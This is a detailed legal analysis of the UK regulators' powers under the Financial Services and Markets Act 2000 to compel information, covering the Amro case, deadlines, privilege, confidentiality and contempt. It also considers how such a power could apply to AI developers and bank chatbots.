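Collins had two main objections. The documents were confidential, so he thought the investigators could demand them only if this was "necessary or expedient" for the investigation. He also thought the FSA could help the SEC only with the allegations already in its New York claim. In his view, the wider request involved Amro and Creon in accusations they had no right to answer.

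### What the Court of Appeal decided

The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed this decision in February 2010. Lord Justice Stanley Burnton, who gave the court's reasons, held that Collins had taken the necessity test from the wrong section. The words "necessary or expedient" are in section 172, which lets investigators question outsiders. For documents, the investigators could rely on section 171, under which they only had to reasonably consider the documents relevant. He called this "a relatively low hurdle". It didn't surprise him that Parliament had given outsiders more protection against questioning than against requests for documents.

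The test was no stricter for confidential documents. Most financial documents are confidential, and other sections of FSMA restrict what the regulator can do with them. The investigators had caused some of the confusion, because they cited both sections in their letters and described the demand as necessary and proportionate. Stanley Burnton suspected that this had misled the judge.

On scope, the Court of Appeal held that Collins had wrongly treated the notice like disclosure in an English lawsuit, where the issues in dispute determine which documents each side must reveal. An investigator often has to read the documents before knowing what to allege. Because the FSA had appointed its investigators to assist the SEC with its case, it was enough that the SEC had given sensible reasons for wanting evidence of similar conduct. The FSA did not have to verify the SEC's claims or decide whether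 the documents would be useful in New York, and English judges should not try to do so.

Amro's lawyers also argued that the notice was too vague. They relied on an earlier case where the court set aside witness summonses because the witnesses could not tell exactly which documents to bring. Stanley Burnton accepted that the SEC and the investigators couldn't name the individual documents they wanted. But section 171 also covers "documents of a specified description", and he gave "all [your] bank statements for 1984" as an example. The recipient must be able to identify what it has to produce, because it risks a penalty if it fails to produce it. Goodman Jones had no difficulty doing this once the FSA removed the unclear phrase.

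The court dealt briefly with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. Any interference with those rights must be proportionate. Stanley Burnton thought the FSA would easily meet this condition where the documents were relevant to suspected financial malpractice, as they were here.

### How much of Amro applies to section 165?

The judgment interprets the powers of investigators and mentions section 165 only in passing, so a court deciding what "reasonably required" means in that section would not have to follow it. Some parts of its reasoning apply to section 165 more easily than others.

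The judgment's reasoning on specificity applies almost unchanged to section 165, which also allows a regulator to demand "documents of a specified description". This may be the most valuable part of the judgment for AI policy, because an outsider rarely knows which documents a laboratory has or what its staff call them. A regulator with this wording could ask for every report on a named model's hacking ability since January without knowing how many there were. A demand for "everything relevant to safety" would be harder to defend, since two honest employees could disagree about what to include.

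The court's refusal to limit the FSA to existing allegations should also apply to section 165, because a supervisor using that section may have no allegation to investigate.

The "relatively low hurdle" is harder to transfer to section 165 because the court was describing a different test. Under section 171, a judge asks whether the investigator could reasonably think the documents relevant, whereas under section 165 the judge asks whether the regulator reasonably required them. This gives the recipient slightly more room to argue. A bank could accept that a document was relevant and still say that the regulator had no use for it. However, Stanley Burnton insisted on applying the words Parliament chose, and a court that followed him would not add a requirement of strict necessity to section 165.

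Proportionality is also less certain. Stanley Burnton's quick answer depended on suspicions of wrongdoing, but section 165 notices often go to firms that nobody suspects. A routine request for a bank's business records would probably still be proportionate. In a tax case, *Regina v Inland Revenue Commissioners Ex Parte Banque Internationale A Luxembourg Sa* (2000), the High Court accepted that demands for a bank's confidential information interfered with its Article 8 rights, but upheld them as lawful and necessary to protect the tax system. A demand for directors' private messages, made without suspicion of wrongdoing, would be much harder to defend.

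Amro's treatment of foreign requests is also relevant to section 165, because section 169 allows a regulator to use its section 165 power at the request of an overseas counterpart, without appointing investigators. If the SEC had wanted documents from a British bank, the FSA could have sent the bank a notice. A British AI regulator with a similar provision could collect documents from a London AI laboratory for a foreign regulator. The FSA could largely take the SEC's request on trust, but whether the AI regulator should do the same would depend on which country was asking.

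### Challenging a notice

A firm that thinks a section 165 notice is unlawful can apply to the High Court for judicial review. It needs the court's permission and must apply promptly, within three months at most. It can argue that the regulator misread the Act, acted irrationally, followed an unfair procedure or interfered disproportionately with somebody's rights. The judge does not decide whether the request was a good idea. If the firm wins, the court will normally quash the notice, but the regulator can often send a narrower one soon afterwards.

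The deadline in the notice will often fall before a normal hearing, so the firm may have to ask for an urgent one, as Amro did. It could instead refuse to answer and raise the same arguments if the regulator started contempt proceedings, but that is riskier.

A 2025 case about publicity indicates how much freedom the courts allow the FCA. The FCA had decided to announce an investigation and name the firm, which its own Enforcement Guide allowed only in exceptional circumstances. The firm challenged the decision in court. Mondaq's *High Court dismisses challenge to naming announcement by the FCA* explains that the judge, Mr Justice Fordham, decided for himself what the guide meant, because interpretation is a matter for the court.

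The court then rejected the firm's argument that the FCA had acted unreasonably. CMS's *High Court dismisses judicial review of the FCA’s decision to name firm* quotes the judge as saying that once he recognised the theme of consumer protection, "it is really the end of the case".

A judge would probably divide a dispute about section 165 in a similar way. If a bank argued that helping the Home Office with a burglary inquiry was not one of the FCA's functions, the judge would decide the point by interpreting FSMA, without deferring to the FCA. If the bank argued that the FCA demanded three years of loan data but needed only two, the judge would probably leave the choice to the FCA. The comparison is imperfect because Fordham was applying the FCA's own policy, and the objective wording of section 165 might justify a closer look at the FCA's reasons.

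Other recent cases point the same way. In *APPG v FCA*, a parliamentary group on fair banking challenged the FCA's response to an independent review of a compensation scheme. One issue was how convincing the FCA's reasons for disagreeing with the review had to be. The law firm Freshfields says the court was particularly emphatic about the FCA's wide discretion, and describes the judgment as part of a recent trend.

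Courts sometimes rule against the FCA. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA's exercise of criminal powers successfully challenged by judicial review* describes one such case, about a search warrant. FCA staff had begun drafting the application under section 176 of FSMA, realised that they needed a different statute, and moved the text onto another template. The resulting application didn't properly fit the new statute. A search warrant is more intrusive than a section 165 notice, so a court has more reason to be strict. But the mistake resembles the one in Amro, where the investigators cited two sections with different tests and lost in the High Court.

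Before sending a notice, a regulator can protect itself by recording why it wants the material. In Amro, the FSA had recorded its questions, the SEC's answers and the factors on each side, and the Court of Appeal relied on that record when it upheld the decision to appoint investigators. The 2025 publicity case shows that judges and opposing lawyers may read such papers closely. According to Mondaq's *High Court upholds FCA decision to announce investigation and name relevant firm*, the FCA's first internal memorandum omitted or underplayed points that Therese Chambers, the decision-maker, thought worth considering, and the case team had to write a second.

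### Why are there so few cases?

No reported case has quashed a section 165 notice, but this is weak evidence about how the courts would treat one, because there may be an unreported ruling and courts can only decide the disputes that firms bring to them.

The Banking Act cases offer little guidance. *A v B Bank*, from the early 1990s, is usually cited for the point that a bank's duty of confidentiality does not excuse it from complying with a section 39 notice. *Price Waterhouse v BCCI Holdings (Luxembourg) SA* (1992) includes a ruling on whether certain accountants' reports were legally privileged. In neither case does the recipient seem to have defeated a notice by showing that the Bank of England did not reasonably require the material.

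Part of the explanation is surely that the test is easy to meet. A regulator with dozens of functions can nearly always connect a question about a bank to one of them, and the bank's lawyers will usually tell the bank so. Challenges are difficult even when it is arguable whether the test is met. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA naming and shaming gets real* (2025) describes the publicity case as another example of how hard it is to overturn an FCA decision.

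A bank also has reasons not to sue its regulator over a request for documents. It owes the regulator a duty of openness, and it may later need approval for a new director or a change to its permission. Suing might also suggest that the documents contain something embarrassing.

Firms and supervisors probably resolve most disagreements by phone, and the law reports don't record the changes they agree on. If a bank says that a request would produce two million emails, the supervisor will often accept a narrower search, because it would have to read them all. The FSA changed the wording of its Amro notice within a week when the accountants raised a sensible query.

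Firms have one reason to sue even if they expect to lose. Regulation Tomorrow points out that a judicial review opens the FCA's decision-making to scrutiny and can expose flaws that it would rather keep private. A large AI developer might find this attractive. It would not depend on the regulator for a licence, it could afford the lawyers, and it might want an early court ruling on the limits of a new power. So Parliament should not assume that an AI version of section 165 would be as free of litigation as the original.

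### Three requests to a bank

Suppose a bank uses an AI chatbot to agree repayment plans with customers who have fallen behind on their loans. The FCA starts to hear that the chatbot is pressing people into plans they cannot afford.

The FCA sends a notice asking for the number of plans the chatbot agreed in each of the last six months, the number of customers who missed their first payment, and the test reports that the bank's managers saw before launch. This request clearly meets the test, because supervising how lenders treat borrowers in difficulty is one of the FCA's functions, and the figures would help it find out whether the problem was real. The bank can also easily identify the documents. The request would still meet the test if the complaints turned out to be wrong.

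Next, the FCA asks for transcripts of all four million conversations the chatbot has had, many of them about lost cards and opening hours. This request is doubtful. Its description is clear, so an objection like the vagueness argument in Amro would fail. But the bank could argue that the FCA does not reasonably require four million transcripts, since a random sample of five thousand would show how the chatbot behaves. It could add that customers disclosed illnesses and divorces in these conversations, which strengthens the privacy argument.

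The FCA's best reply would be that it planned to search the full set with its own software for rare but serious failures, which a sample could easily miss. If it had a worked-out plan, a court would probably uphold the notice, perhaps after the FCA agreed to leave out the conversations about opening hours. The bank would have a reasonable chance of winning if the FCA had asked for everything merely because storage is cheap.

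Finally, AISI tells the FCA that the chatbot's developer once gave the bank a confidential report on whether the underlying model could help make a biological weapon. The FCA sends the bank a notice solely because AISI wants to see the report. This fails the test, because assessing biological weapons risks is not a function that FSMA gives the FCA. The duty to cooperate with other bodies, as the Court of Appeal quoted it in Amro, covers bodies with functions similar to the regulator's and bodies that deal with financial crime, and AISI is neither. The FCA could demand the same report if it wanted to check how carefully the bank had vetted its supplier.

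## How are the questions and the deadline set?

The regulator writes the questions in a section 165 notice and chooses the deadline. FSMA says the deadline must be reasonable but sets no minimum, and no court seems to have set one in a reported case. Supervisors often ask informally first, and in a complicated investigation they may show the recipient a draft notice.

### Asking before demanding

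In its supervision manual, the FCA says it prefers to get information through an open and cooperative relationship, and will use its statutory powers if this seems unlikely to work. A supervisor can ask by phone, at a meeting or by email, and the FCA expects the firm to answer "truthfully, fully and promptly". The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that firms regularly provide information they are not strictly compelled to give, because refusing might breach their duty of openness.

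In enforcement investigations, by contrast, the FCA's standard practice is to use its statutory powers. Its *Conduct of typical enforcement investigations* (2025), a chapter of the current Enforcement Guide, gives fairness, transparency and efficiency as the reasons. The Bank of England's *Regulatory Investigations Guide* (2024), which covers PRA investigations, has the same default and gives the same reasons.

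Neither regulator explains those reasons at length, but a formal demand clearly helps a recipient who owes confidentiality to someone else, as the accountants in the Amro case did. Mondaq's *FCA enforcement powers and practical tips for dealing with information requests* advises firms to find out which power the FCA is relying on before they respond.

The FCA will usually ask people with no professional connection to financial services, such as fraud victims, to help voluntarily rather than compel them. An AI developer with no financial customers might get the same treatment if the FCA wanted its records for someone else's case, but a developer that sells to banks probably would not.

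Most of the published procedure concerns investigations, which are a small part of the regulators' work. The Bank of England had nine open at the end of 2025, counting each firm and individual separately.

The FCA's informal approach also covers some suppliers. Its rules require a firm to take reasonable steps to ensure that suppliers under "material outsourcing" arrangements (broadly, those the firm could not safely do without) deal openly with the FCA. When the firm signs or renews such a contract, it should check that the terms require the supplier to cooperate and to let the FCA into its premises. So if a bank outsourced its lending decisions to Anthropic, the contract should require Anthropic to answer the FCA's questions about that service, even though section 165 does not cover suppliers to banks. The FCA would normally ask the bank first. If Anthropic refused to cooperate, the FCA's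 complaint would be against the bank, and the bank would have to enforce the contract.

### What the notice asks for

Under section 165 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the regulator can require a firm to provide information or produce documents, and in either case it can name an item or describe a class of items. If the FCA were looking into the repayment chatbot from the previous section, its notice to the bank could include all four kinds of request.

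| | Specified | Of a specified description |
|---|---|---|
| Produce documents | The minutes of the board meeting on 12 March | All board minutes since January that mention the chatbot |
| Provide information | The number of plans the chatbot agreed in June | Details of every case in which staff overrode the chatbot |

The bank can answer the first request by finding one file. For the second, it has to search and decide what counts as a mention. The information requests may take more work, because the bank might have to count the plans itself if it has no total recorded for June, and ask staff what they remember about the overrides.

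Section 165 is less clear about how far a regulator can make a firm create new facts. Counting the plans is surely "providing information", since the bank already has the underlying records. But suppose the FCA told the bank to put a thousand invented customers through the chatbot and report how it treated them. The bank could say that this is an order to run an experiment, and that section 165 covers only what the bank knows or can work out from its records. The FCA could reply that the result is information like any other. The bank seems to have the better argument on the ordinary meaning of the words, although a supervised bank would probably run the test anyway. An AI developer might not, so a law for AI should say expressly whether the regulator can order such tests.

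The regulator can require information in any form it "may reasonably require". For example, it could send ten banks the same spreadsheet so that it can compare their answers. This power applies only to information, not documents, so the regulator can't use it to make a bank reformat its board minutes.

The notice also specifies the place for delivery. Subsection (2) requires only the period to be reasonable, but a firm could still challenge an absurd choice of place by judicial review. Today the place might be a secure website, and this matters less to a bank than having enough time to collect the files.

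A notice under section 165 need not give reasons, but a financial stability notice under section 165A must. A sensible regulator would usually explain its purpose anyway, because a bank that knows why the FCA wants the override cases can point out if a different database would be more useful.

### Drafts and extensions

The FCA may send a draft request first when an investigation is complex and the timetable allows. The recipient usually has no more than three business days to comment. The FCA asks whether the recipient can practically meet the proposed deadline, so it is not really inviting the recipient to dispute the FCA's need for the material. The FCA then confirms or amends the request.

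Once the FCA has issued the final version of a request, it will not usually extend the deadline without "compelling reasons", whether or not it sent a draft first. A firm that expects trouble meeting the deadline should therefore tell the FCA early.

These rules have changed little. The FCA's previous *Enforcement Guide* also ruled out drafts for straightforward requests that a firm could reasonably answer on time. The current guide omits that sentence but reserves drafts for complex investigations, which has much the same effect. The FCA's *Enforcement Guide (Amendment) Instrument 2026* (2026), in force from 31 July, did not change the rules on timing.

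In PRA investigations, the Bank of England may also send a draft and consider comments on it. The final requirement typically specifies the type of information, its form and the deadline. The Bank's guide doesn't specify how long recipients have to comment on a draft, or when the Bank will extend a deadline for information. The PRA meets the subjects of its investigations early on to discuss what it will need from them. The FCA decides case by case whether to hold such a meeting.

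Outsiders rarely see the dates and reminders in a section 165 request. The Bank publishes a list of cases where it has disclosed the PRA's use of its supervisory powers. In July 2026 the list had eleven entries going back to 2014, including cancelled permissions and requirements on Barclays about whistleblowing, but the Bank labels none of them as a demand for information. The nearest dated example is probably the Amro notice, but investigators issued it under section 171.

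In a hypothetical timetable for the chatbot request, the FCA sends the bank a draft on Monday, asking for the board minutes, the monthly figures and five thousand transcripts within ten business days. On Thursday the bank replies that it can send the minutes the next day. The figures will take the full ten days because they come from two systems that don't match, and the transcripts are with a supplier in California that needs three weeks to extract them. On Friday the FCA issues the final notice, with a separate deadline for each item.

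If the bank asks on day nine for another fortnight because the analyst is on holiday, the FCA will probably refuse. It would be more sympathetic if the supplier's systems had failed. The bank would do best to send whatever it had finished and explain exactly what was missing, because failure to meet the deadline can lead to court proceedings or a fine.

### What makes a period reasonable?

Under section 165, the recipient must answer "before the end of such reasonable period as may be specified". The regulator specifies the period, but whether it is reasonable is an objective test, like "reasonably required", so a court could decide for itself whether the recipient had enough time. The court would probably give weight to the regulator's view of how urgent the matter was.

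The deadline depends most obviously on the amount of work. A day may be enough to produce one set of minutes but far too short for three years of loan data. In its February 2026 discussion paper, *Future banking data*, the PRA accepted that supplying data can be a substantial cost for firms. A short deadline adds to that cost because the bank has to take people off other work.

Urgency can justify a deadline that would otherwise be too short. If depositors are withdrawing their money, the PRA may need to know by the afternoon how much cash a bank has left, and an accurate answer next week would be useless. The same deadline would be hard to defend if the PRA wanted the figure for a research paper. It would also be hard to defend giving a bank only two days to answer if the regulator had waited two months before asking.

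Records held abroad, in an archive or by a supplier take longer to collect, and foreign privacy law may require checks before they leave the country. AI developers would often face these delays, since most keep their records outside the UK. But a firm shouldn't get much extra time for delays caused by its own poor record-keeping. If a bank's complaints are spread across forty inboxes because it ignored the FCA's record-keeping rules, the FCA could fairly say that a properly run bank would have answered in a week.

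A deadline from elsewhere in financial regulation shows how much preparation matters. Banks, building societies and credit unions must keep a file showing what each customer has on deposit, so that the compensation scheme can repay people quickly if the firm fails. According to the Bank of England's *Supervision* page for credit unions, they must be able to supply this file within 24 hours of a request. Even a small credit union can do this because the rules require it to have the file ready before any request arrives.

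The other deadline is much longer. Under the Early Account Scheme, which the Bank introduced in January 2024, a firm under investigation writes a detailed factual account of what happened and supplies the evidence. The firm usually has six months from when the Bank compels it to produce the account. It has to interview people, read old emails and work out who knew what, which it could not have done before it knew the subject of the investigation.

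An AI regulator would face the same choice. If it required developers to keep an incident log in a set format, it could reasonably demand the log within a day. If it waited until after an accident to ask for this information, the developer might need weeks to reconstruct events from chat messages and system records.

### Demands "without delay"

Subsection (3) provides a faster route. An officer with the regulator's written authorisation can require information or documents "without delay" rather than within a reasonable period. The PRA's *Requiring information and documents from firms*, a page from the old FSA handbook, records that the FSA had the same two routes.

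The Act counts the regulator's agents as officers, so the FCA could authorise an outside accountant or a computer forensics specialist. An authorised officer can require information from anyone who can receive an ordinary notice, including insurers' suppliers and critical third parties.

Parliament limited the officer's discretion by defining "specified", for an officer's demand, as specified in the authorisation rather than in the notice, as it is for an ordinary notice. If the authorisation covers records of the chatbot's repayment plans, the officer can't also ask on arrival for the directors' expense claims. The material must still meet the "reasonably required" test. The regulator could write a broad authorisation, but it would have to justify the breadth if the firm went to court.

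"Without delay" probably means as soon as the recipient can practically do it. A manager can hand over a printed report in minutes, but a bank would need longer to count four million conversations, even if an officer demanded the figure immediately. This route therefore works best for documents that already exist, especially when the regulator fears that somebody may alter or delete them. The 2013 text of the PRA's *Financial Stability and Market Confidence Sourcebook* mentions urgent cases as a reason to use the PRA's statutory powers without delay.

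Section 165 does not give the officer a right to force entry. The regulator's rules require authorised firms to admit FCA representatives during reasonable business hours, with or without notice, but the FCA needs a search warrant under section 176 to enter by force. These access rules don't apply to an AI developer that merely supplies an insurer, so an officer might have to make the demand without being let into its offices.

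### Checking the answer

Section 165 lets the regulator require the recipient to verify information and authenticate documents in any manner the regulator reasonably requires. Verifying information means confirming that it is true, and authenticating a document means confirming that it is genuine. A regulator may need both, because an authentic board minute can accurately record a director's false statement.

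The Act does not list methods of verification. For a simple figure, the FCA might accept a signed statement from the responsible manager. A senior manager similarly attests to a firm's account under the Bank of England's Early Account Scheme. A manager who has to sign is likely to ask more questions before the answer goes out. For a figure that would decide whether thousands of borrowers got compensation, the FCA could reasonably ask the bank's auditor to repeat the count.

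These checks work less well when the recipient controls all the evidence. Suppose an AI developer told the FCA that its model misread 2% of an insurer's medical reports in testing. The FCA could ask for an independent statistician to check that figure against the developer's test records, which would catch an arithmetic mistake or an invented number. But if the developer had tested the model only on neatly typed reports, the 2% would be correct and still badly understate the error rate on handwritten ones. The FCA would have to ask separately how the developer chose the reports.

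## What may a recipient withhold, and what follows a refusal or a false answer?

The recipient of a section 165 notice can withhold legally privileged material, and banks have some extra protection for their customers' confidential information. A recipient cannot refuse on grounds of commercial secrecy. One that ignores a notice can face contempt proceedings, and one that lies in reply commits a crime, but regulators seldom pursue contempt or prosecution. Authorised firms have more to fear from the regulator's own powers to fine them, ban their managers and withdraw their permission to carry on regulated activities.

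### Legal advice

Section 413 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, in its July 2024 text, stops the regulators from demanding "protected items" under any of their FSMA powers. The Act's explanatory notes describe the definition as materially identical to the one for legal privilege in the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. For the bank with the repayment chatbot, protected items might include:

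- an email in which the bank's lawyer advises whether the chatbot complies with the FCA's lending rules;
- a statistician's report that the bank commissioned to defend itself against a claim by borrowers;
- a summary of events that the bank wrote for its lawyer and attached to a request for advice.

The bank may withhold the statistician's report only because it commissioned the report for legal proceedings. If it had commissioned the same report to decide whether to keep the chatbot, the FCA could demand it.

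An attachment also has to qualify in its own right. If the bank emails its lawyer the test results from before the launch, it can withhold the email but not the results, because its engineers did not produce them to get legal advice. An AI developer that had its lawyers commission all its safety tests could argue that it can withhold the results because they were made in connection with legal advice. A court would probably ask what the tests were mainly for, and the argument would be weak if the engineers had used the results to decide whether to release the model.

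The protection does not apply to anything held "with the intention of furthering a criminal purpose", such as a lawyer's email explaining how to backdate a contract. Under the section, the recipient may still volunteer privileged material, which a firm might do if the advice shows that it acted in good faith.

FSMA has no equivalent protection for trade secrets. A bank can't withhold its fraud-detection rules on the grounds that they would be valuable to a competitor, and an AI developer that supplies an insurer couldn't withhold its test methods on those grounds either. Instead, the Act restricts what the regulator can do with the material after obtaining it.

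### Bank customers' confidences

Banks owe their customers a duty of confidentiality, and section 175(5) of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as it stood in September 2026, gives that duty limited protection. Nobody has to disclose information that they hold in confidence "by virtue of carrying on the business of banking" unless one of four exceptions applies:

- the bank, or a member of its group, is under investigation;
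- the customer, or a member of the customer's group, is under investigation;
- the customer consents;
- the "investigating authority" has specifically authorised the demand.

Parliament evidently wrote these exceptions with formal investigations in mind. The protection covers every demand under Part XI of the Act, including a section 165 notice, but a supervisor can send such a notice without investigating anyone. If the FCA asked for the account histories of two hundred named borrowers, the first two exceptions would not apply, and getting consent from every borrower would be impractical.

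That leaves specific authorisation. The Act's definition of "investigating authority" includes the FCA, so the FCA could probably authorise its own request, as long as someone there had considered the customers' records. The protection therefore makes the regulator consider the records before demanding them, but is unlikely to keep them from a regulator that wants them. If the FCA only wanted to know how the chatbot treated people, the bank could often avoid the problem by removing the names.

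The protection in section 175(5) applies only to banking, so an AI developer that promised its customers confidentiality could not rely on it, even if their conversations with its model were more private than a bank statement.

### Documents in someone else's hands

A bank can't avoid producing documents by keeping them with a supplier. Under section 175(1), if a regulator has power to require a person to produce a document that a third person appears to have, the regulator can use that power against the third person. If an AI developer stored the chatbot's transcripts for the bank, the FCA could demand them from the developer.

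Section 175(1) partly closes the gap left by section 165, which does not cover suppliers to banks. How far it goes is less clear, but a court would probably confine it to documents that the bank owns or has a right to obtain. Section 165 does not limit a notice to documents that the bank owns, so the FCA could argue that it has power to require the bank to produce the developer's own test reports, and can therefore demand them from the developer. But on that reading the FCA could get a document from almost anyone by first naming it in a notice to a bank, which would make the careful list of recipients in section 165 nearly pointless.

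The power also covers only documents, so the FCA could not use it to make the developer compile new figures. But once somebody has produced a document, the regulator can require an explanation of it from that person or from certain people connected with them, including past and present employees, directors, auditors and lawyers. A former engineer, for example, might have to explain what a column in a test report meant. If a recipient fails to produce a document, the regulator can ask where it is.

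### Answers that incriminate the person giving them

People in England can usually refuse to answer a question if the answer might help to convict them. Part XI does not mention this privilege. The courts have held that several similar powers override it, including one in the Banking Act 1987, because an inquiry into financial misconduct would achieve little if everyone involved could stay silent. Recipients therefore probably have to answer a section 165 notice even if the answer would incriminate them.

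Section 174 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, in its August 2026 text, limits the use of some compelled answers. If somebody is charged with a crime after an investigator has required them to answer questions, the prosecution generally can't use the answers unless the defence brings them up first. The same limit applies when a regulator tries to fine the person for market abuse. Offences of lying are an exception, since otherwise nobody could be prosecuted for a false answer. The answers remain admissible in other proceedings, such as a claim by investors.

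Section 174 does not cover replies to section 165 notices. It applies to "a statement made to an investigator" in response to a requirement under section 171, 172, 173 or 175, and it defines an investigator as a person appointed under section 167, 168 or, in some cases, 169. A supervisor who sends a section 165 notice is not appointed under those sections and is not using any of the listed powers.

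A person who incriminated themselves in reply to a section 165 notice would have to rely on the general law for protection. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that the trial of Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of Guinness, was unfair because prosecutors used answers that government inspectors had compelled him to give. An English judge can exclude evidence that would make a trial unfair, and would probably exclude a compelled confession. Documents that existed before the notice have much weaker protection, because nobody was forced to write them.

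A manager the FCA already suspects of a crime therefore has clearer protection if an investigator asks the questions than if a supervisor asks them in a section 165 notice, which is a little odd. The gap may do little harm in practice, since most notices go to companies and ask for business records. But if Parliament gave an AI regulator a similar power, and the regulator used it to ask individual researchers what they knew about an accident, it would be sensible to extend section 174's protection to their replies.

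### What the regulator may do with the material

Section 348 makes it an offence for the FCA or the PRA to disclose confidential information without consent, unless an exception applies. Information is confidential if it concerns anyone's business or other affairs and the regulator received it for its functions. It stops being confidential once it lawfully becomes public, or if the regulator summarises it so that nobody can tell whom it concerns. Both the person who supplied the information and the person it is about may need to consent to disclosure.

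Section 349 lets the Treasury make exceptions by regulations, and those exceptions are fairly broad. The FCA can disclose material to help with its own public work or the PRA's work. It can also disclose material for a criminal investigation anywhere in the world, and for various civil and tribunal proceedings.

The Upper Tribunal's decision in *Ancean Limited v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) explains how these rules fit together. Ancean had applied for permission to advise on mortgages and insurance, among other things. The FCA refused in February 2024 because of concerns about the past conduct of Ancean's sole director at an investment firm. He denies wrongdoing. Ancean challenged the refusal in the tribunal and supplied 54 documents to support its case.

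A separate FCA team was pursuing two other people from the same investment firm. It had a duty to disclose anything that might help their defence, but it had not looked at Ancean's documents in case the law prevented it from using them for another purpose. The FCA asked Ancean for consent, and Ancean refused.

Ancean relied on a common-law rule about documents that one side in a lawsuit must give the other. The side that receives them can normally use them only for that lawsuit, because the court has invaded someone's privacy for a limited purpose. Ancean argued that the FCA was in the same position and would need permission for each further use of identified documents.

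Judge Rupert Jones disagreed, holding that sections 348 and 349 and the Treasury's regulations were a complete code that displaced any common-law restriction. He described section 348 as a "ringfencing" rule. Information can move between FCA teams that need it for the FCA's public functions, but it can leave the FCA only with consent or under an exception.

Ancean had not supplied its documents in response to a section 165 notice, but the judge's reasoning clearly covers compelled material. He said that Parliament considered section 348 sufficient protection when the FCA compels someone to supply information on pain of contempt, so it must also be sufficient for documents that a party chooses to file in a tribunal. He was also concerned that the FCA, which feeds documents into its intelligence systems, would have a blind spot if Ancean's argument forced it to keep one small group of them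 separate.

A firm that answers a narrow question about its chatbot should therefore expect the answer to reach the FCA's enforcement staff. The answer is better protected from disclosure to the public. When the FCA refused one freedom of information request, it explained that section 348 gave it an absolute exemption, so it did not have to consider whether publication would be in the public interest. The penalty for unlawful disclosure is up to two years in prison, a fine or both.

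This would probably reassure an AI developer about competitors and journalists, but less so about other authorities. The exception for criminal investigations covers foreign ones, so the FCA could give a British insurer's file on an American developer to American prosecutors. The regulations also allow disclosure to a Secretary of State to help with the minister's public functions. AISI is part of a government department, so the FCA might be able to share a developer's safety report with it, provided the FCA had originally obtained the report for its own purposes. However, it is unclear whether AISI's research, which no statute requires, counts as a public function.

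### Penalties under the Act

Section 177 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as it stood in April 2024, contains the main penalties for obstructing the regulators. The table lists them from lightest to heaviest. The two-year limit on prison for contempt comes from the general law.

| Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Intentionally obstructing a search under a warrant | Three months in prison, a fine or both |
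| Failing to comply with a notice, without reasonable excuse | Punishment as if for contempt of court: two years in prison or an unlimited fine |
| Knowingly or recklessly giving false or misleading information | Two years in prison, a fine or both |
| Falsifying, hiding or destroying documents relevant to an investigation | Two years in prison, a fine or both |

These penalties apply to anyone who receives a notice, including an insurer's supplier that the FCA has never authorised.

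### Contempt and the Neville Registrars case

If a recipient refuses to comply with a section 165 notice, section 177 lets whoever imposed the requirement certify the failure to the High Court (in Scotland, the Court of Session). The refusal is not itself a crime under that section, but if the court finds that the recipient had no reasonable excuse, it can punish the recipient as if for contempt. If the recipient is a company, the court can also punish any director or other officer. The wording does not require personal fault, though a judge would surely want some evidence of fault before sending anyone to prison.

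The Act does not define a reasonable excuse. A fire that destroyed the records would presumably qualify, as would an honest attempt that failed because the deadline was impossible. A duty of confidentiality to a client probably would not, given how the Court of Appeal treated it in Amro. The hardest case for AI would be a developer whose own government had forbidden it to answer. A court might accept that excuse if the developer faced prosecution at home, but would be much less sympathetic if the developer had asked for the ban.

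The High Court's *The Financial Conduct Authority v Neville Registrars Ltd* (2019) seems to be the only detailed judgment on the certificate. The FCA had appointed investigators under section 168 to look into a matter that did not involve wrongdoing by Neville, a company that keeps share registers. In April 2018 one investigator required Neville to provide information, and in October another replaced that requirement with a new one. In March 2019 the FCA certified to the court that Neville had failed to comply.

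Neville and the FCA then settled everything except the FCA's claim for £1,840 in legal costs. Neville argued that the certificate was invalid. Section 177 allows "the person imposing the requirement" to certify a failure to comply. Neville said this person was Cawser, but a lawyer in the FCA's enforcement department had signed the certificate on the FCA's behalf.

The FCA had not prepared well for this argument. Its papers described the requirements as its own, although the investigators had issued them. In his formal supporting statement, Cawser gave only the FCA's opinion that Neville had failed to comply, not his own. Mr Justice Morgan was plainly annoyed that the FCA "offered no assistance of any kind" on the meaning of an important section, and he had to do the research himself.

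He still found for the FCA. The Act describes a section 168 investigator as acting on behalf of the authority that appointed them, so the FCA could say that it had imposed the requirement through Cawser. Morgan did not decide whether Cawser could also have certified the failure. If Cawser alone had been entitled to certify it, the FCA would have lost, because nothing in Cawser's statement amounted to a certificate.

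The point should rarely arise under section 165, because the regulator normally sends the notice in its own name. It could matter when an authorised officer demands documents on the spot. The safest course then would be for the FCA to certify the failure to comply and for the officer to give evidence of it.

Neville also complained about having to gather the information at its own expense. Morgan replied that the Act does not require the FCA to pay, and that he was not persuaded the burden was disproportionate. Section 165 does not provide for payment either, so a recipient should expect to bear its own costs.

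The case suggests that contempt is not a quick remedy. Nearly eleven months passed between the first requirement and the certificate, and the court never had to decide whether Neville was in default. Morgan found only one earlier application under section 177, from 2003. Others may have produced no published judgment, but the regulators clearly don't apply often. The threat may still have worked, since Neville and the FCA resolved their dispute after the FCA went to court.

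### Searching the premises

If a recipient refuses to produce documents, the regulator can ask a justice of the peace for a search warrant instead of waiting for the High Court to punish the refusal. Section 176, as set out in a February 2026 copy of *Part XI Information Gathering and Investigations*, allows a warrant in three situations.

In the simplest case, the FCA can apply for a search warrant when someone has failed to comply with all or part of a requirement, such as a section 165 notice, and there are reasonable grounds to believe that the required material is on the premises. So if the bank produced its board minutes but withheld the chatbot's test reports, the FCA could apply for a warrant to look for the reports.

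The regulator can also seek a warrant without first sending a notice if it reasonably believes that the occupier would ignore the notice, or would remove, tamper with or destroy the documents. This applies only to the premises of certain people, including authorised firms and anyone who provides a service to an FCA investment firm. An AI developer that sold its model to a small stockbroker could therefore face a search without warning, while one that sold the same model to a large insurer would normally receive a notice first. Parliament probably did not consider this difference.

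The remaining situation is a suspected offence listed in section 168, such as insider dealing, that has a maximum sentence of at least two years. There must again be reason to think that a notice would fail, but the premises can belong to anyone.

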